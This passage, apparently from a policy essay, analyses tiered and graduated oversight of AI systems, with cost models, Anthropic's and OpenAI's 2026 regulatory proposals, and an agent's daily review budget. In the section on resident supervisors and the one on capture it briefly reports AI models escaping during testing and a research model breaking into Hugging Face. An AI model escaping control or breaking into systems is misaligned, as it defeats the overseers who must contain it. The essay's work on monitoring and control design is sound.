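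The position of the threshold and the amount of review in the lower tier also matter. If the company mistakes a $1 million task for a $100,000 one, the task stays in the upper tier, so the mistake changes nothing. If the lower tier had eight hours of review instead of four, a misclassified $100,000 task would cost only $2,632, and the tiers would be cheaper at any error rate. However, every $1,000 task would cost $283 more, so the extra hours are worth buying only if more than about one in 40 lower-tier tasks is really a $100,000 one.

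Overestimating costs much less than underestimating, so a company that is unsure should round up. Under the smooth schedule, an estimate ten times too high wastes $281, while one ten times too low costs an extra $1,339.

### Four parts

A combined design would monitor everything with software, increase oversight gradually within each tier, change the kind of oversight at a few thresholds, and halt any activity whose risk is intolerable.

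| Part | Earlier problem it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: software monitors every action | A dangerous system can sit in a tier where nobody is looking | Computing power, false alarms and some privacy |
| Slope: more review as the stakes rise within a tier | One tier can cover a thousandfold range of risk | Finer estimates, and records that let an auditor check sampling rates |
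| Lines: a new kind of oversight at a few points | Some safeguards do little until they are complete | Disputes over classification, and a reason to stay just below |
| Stop line: the activity halts | Extra review can't remove errors that no reviewer can see | Lost benefits, and a need for someone with the authority to refuse |

The floor can also save reviewers time. If software removes 80% of a task's expected loss before a person starts, the formula cuts the person's review by 3.2 hours. This assumes people are equally good at finding the errors the software missed. That is doubtful, because software will tend to catch the easier ones.

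In the basic cost model, there is no need for a stop line, since each extra hour of review removes 39% of the remaining expected loss. A stop line is needed because reviewers can't see some errors. If these errors account for 5% of a $100 million expected loss, $5 million remains however long the review lasts. A company that would earn only $1 million from the task should drop it because the expected loss exceeds the profit. A stop line also rules out some profitable activities, because the people harmed may not share in the profit and money can't make up for deaths.

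Testing usually can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, so a stop line also needs a rule for what happens when the risk is uncertain. Work stops in that case if the developer has to show that the risk is tolerable, but continues if a regulator has to show that it isn't. Putting the burden of proof on the developer will sometimes block harmless systems, which is a good reason to reserve that rule for irreversible disasters.

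A design with four parts takes more work to maintain than a single threshold, and every line gives teams another reason to understate their stakes. If upkeep takes 200 hours a year, the design has to save $20,000 a year to be worthwhile. Avoiding the tenfold error in the table on two $100,000 tasks would save enough. A small firm whose agent only drafts emails will probably never face such an error, and could manage with the floor and a single line.

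### Supervisors who stay

Banks and nuclear plants already work under something like the combined design. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve gave each of the eight largest bank groups its own team of 15 to 20 supervisors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors in offices at power plants. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so working on site isn't essential. It matters more that the same people follow a company continuously and can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings.

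Large banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, which provide a floor of information. Supervisors usually start by asking whether the bank's own methods for finding and managing risks are sound. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer looks wrong, and they can meet the bank more often when they are worried. Oversight therefore rises gradually, but only for banks large enough to get a dedicated team.

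This arrangement suits frontier AI because much of the danger arises between releases. OpenAI's models escaped during testing and research in July and September 2026, so an inspection tied to product launches would have come at the wrong time. There are also few companies to supervise. Covering six frontier developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 90 to 120 supervisors.

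AI supervisors, however, would have no agreed measure of a model's safety. Nuclear regulators can ask for the yearly chance of core damage, and bank supervisors have standard estimates of how much a bank could lose on its investments. AI supervisors would have to rely more on judgement and on information that the company had selected. They might also grow too friendly with the people they watch, or hope to work for them later at a much higher salary.

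### Anthropic's ladder and Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, with stricter rules if the threat grew, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's accompanying framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no revenue, which California and New York exempt from the states' heavier duties.

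Developers above these lines would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish regular risk reports, secure their whole development environment and pay at least one independent evaluator to review their work. The government could block or deter a deployment that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of even 1% would be $100 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

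In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims for a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that scale with risk. Today's models would need transparency and basic oversight, while the most advanced might need something closer to the regulation of nuclear power or finance. Anthropic has not said at what capability each rung should begin. The roadmap also sets a floor for the company itself. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

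*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases.

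This power to block is a stop line, because it applies when a model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but a process doesn't determine how much risk is unacceptable. The rule still needs a number, or at least a description of the evidence a developer must produce.

The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version for models that advance the frontier. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but not for the kind of laboratory trial Anthropic used to test whether a model helps novices with biology. A waiting period also ends on schedule even if the results are bad, so it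 can protect the public only if someone has the power to extend it.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose the delay without an incident prompting it or a threshold requiring it, which shows that a company can slow down gradually, but also how much depends on the company's own choice. Amodei concedes this, arguing that one defecting company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely.

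Amodei thinks any federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would add a slope to rules that otherwise work in steps, because a company that has to pay for the harm it negligently causes has a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met every legal requirement. This incentive extends only to damages the company can afford to pay.

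Mowshowitz is much less convinced that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. He considers even the industry's best practice woefully inadequate, and thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages other companies to race. He and Amodei disagree mainly about where the stop line belongs. Amodei believes companies can build more capable systems safely if they slow down, and opposes a general pause. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control such systems would put the line at or below today's frontier, however much the slope beneath it improved.

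### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that further scaling should depend on whether developers can show that their systems remain safe and under human control. He did not announce an immediate slowdown, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

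*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a sensible floor for a combined design, because the rest of the design relies on it. If monitors can no longer follow a model's behaviour, nobody can estimate its stakes well enough to place it on a slope or in a tier.

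OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives probabilities *q₁* to *qₙ* to the *n* tokens that actually come next. Its perplexity is

exp(−(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives each a probability of 1 in 4 has a lower perplexity, 4. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit simply by training more efficiently.

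This score has serious weaknesses as a trigger for oversight, though. Scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and counts tokens in the same way. A single score also can't distinguish a model that excels at biology from one that excels at hacking, and trial-and-error training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. The score would work best as an initial filter, the role that Koessler and colleagues gave to compute.

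OpenAI has not proposed where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty for breaking the rules would be. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea of a movable limit, since a developer that couldn't show its safeguards were sufficient would have to stop until it could. But it is a fair criticism of the current proposal. If each developer decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, it will be judging its own evidence while a product is waiting to be released, as OpenAI did with Astra. Developers may also struggle to agree on a method. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find pacing difficult, even before it tried to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

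### Capture and over-broad control

Many people distrust rules that the leading companies write for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may just want rules that protect their position and block new competitors. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the guidance of a company that is winning the race.

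Anthropic's thresholds exempt start-ups, which partly answers the charge, but a challenger could still be at a disadvantage once it outgrows the exemption. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue pays 4% of it, while one with $20 billion pays 0.1%. Lawmakers could reduce this disparity by phasing in the paperwork as revenue grows, while keeping the safety requirements the same for equally dangerous models. Amodei also wants stronger export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. These measures may improve security, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

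The suspicion that companies are acting out of self-interest is a strong reason to let someone else set the thresholds, even though it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that some AI expertise has to exist outside the companies. It would also help to pay evaluators from a common fund and assign them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own.

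The opposite worry is that governments will control too much. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that most of the danger lies in particular capabilities and in who can use them, so regulating whole systems is indirect and often inefficient. Stout would consider identity checks for access to the most sensitive capabilities and clear rules against specific misuses. Licensed verifiers would need wide powers to demand information but, like credit-rating agencies, would depend on fees from the firms they assess. Heavy oversight could also slow the spread of AI systems that defend against attacks.

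This is a good argument against extending frontier rules to every firm that uses AI. It works less well inside a frontier laboratory, where the system itself can be dangerous before any customer has access. For example, identity checks would not have stopped the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

Capture and overreach also call for different remedies. A supervisor with wide discretion can respond to surprises, but can also go easy on a friend or punish a critic. Fixed lines limit both kinds of abuse but are easier to evade. A combined design can let supervisors decide how closely to look, while requiring published criteria and a right of appeal before they halt anything.

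### The agent's working day

None of these proposals would cover the company that uses an agent for emails, refunds, code and laboratory supplies, but the company can apply the same design. For all four tasks, the floor is software that checks every action and keeps a log the agent can't edit.

| Task | Slope | Line where the kind of check changes | Stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft emails | People read a share that grows with the number of recipients | Confidential data: a person approves before sending | The agent can't send out the customer database |
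| Issue refunds | People check a share equal to the amount divided by $500 | Changed bank details: someone confirms them with the customer | Refunds halt at twice the usual daily total |
| Change production code | Review hours rise with the logarithm of the expected loss | Login or payment systems: another team reviews the change | The agent can't delete backups or turn off its monitor |
| Order laboratory supplies | A chemist samples more of the hazardous or large orders | Anything off the approved list: a chemist signs | The agent can't order materials for chemical weapons |

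Whether this is practical depends on how much time the reviewers have. Suppose the agent sends 3,000 emails a day, and people read 1% of them at two minutes each, which takes an hour. It issues 500 refunds averaging $60, all below $500, so people check about 60 of them in two hours. The chemist needs another two hours for samples and unlisted orders. Of 20 code changes, 15 have expected losses too small to justify human review, four have expected losses of $1,000 each, and one has an expected loss of $10,000. Under the formula, those last five need 20.7 hours of review.

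The automated monitor adds about 400 false flags a day, at the rate Anthropic measured across 100,000 actions, and checking them takes 13.3 hours. That brings the total review time to 39 hours a day, but the company's four reviewers have only about 33.

The company could make up the difference by setting the length of code reviews as if an hour cost about $185 instead of $100. Each of the five reviews would then be about 1.2 hours shorter, and total expected losses would rise by $850. A fifth reviewer would prevent those losses for $800 a day, so hiring one is just worthwhile. Until then, the company should take the missing hours from the code reviews, where losing an hour raises the risk by a known amount. The chemist should examine every unlisted order, even on a busy day.
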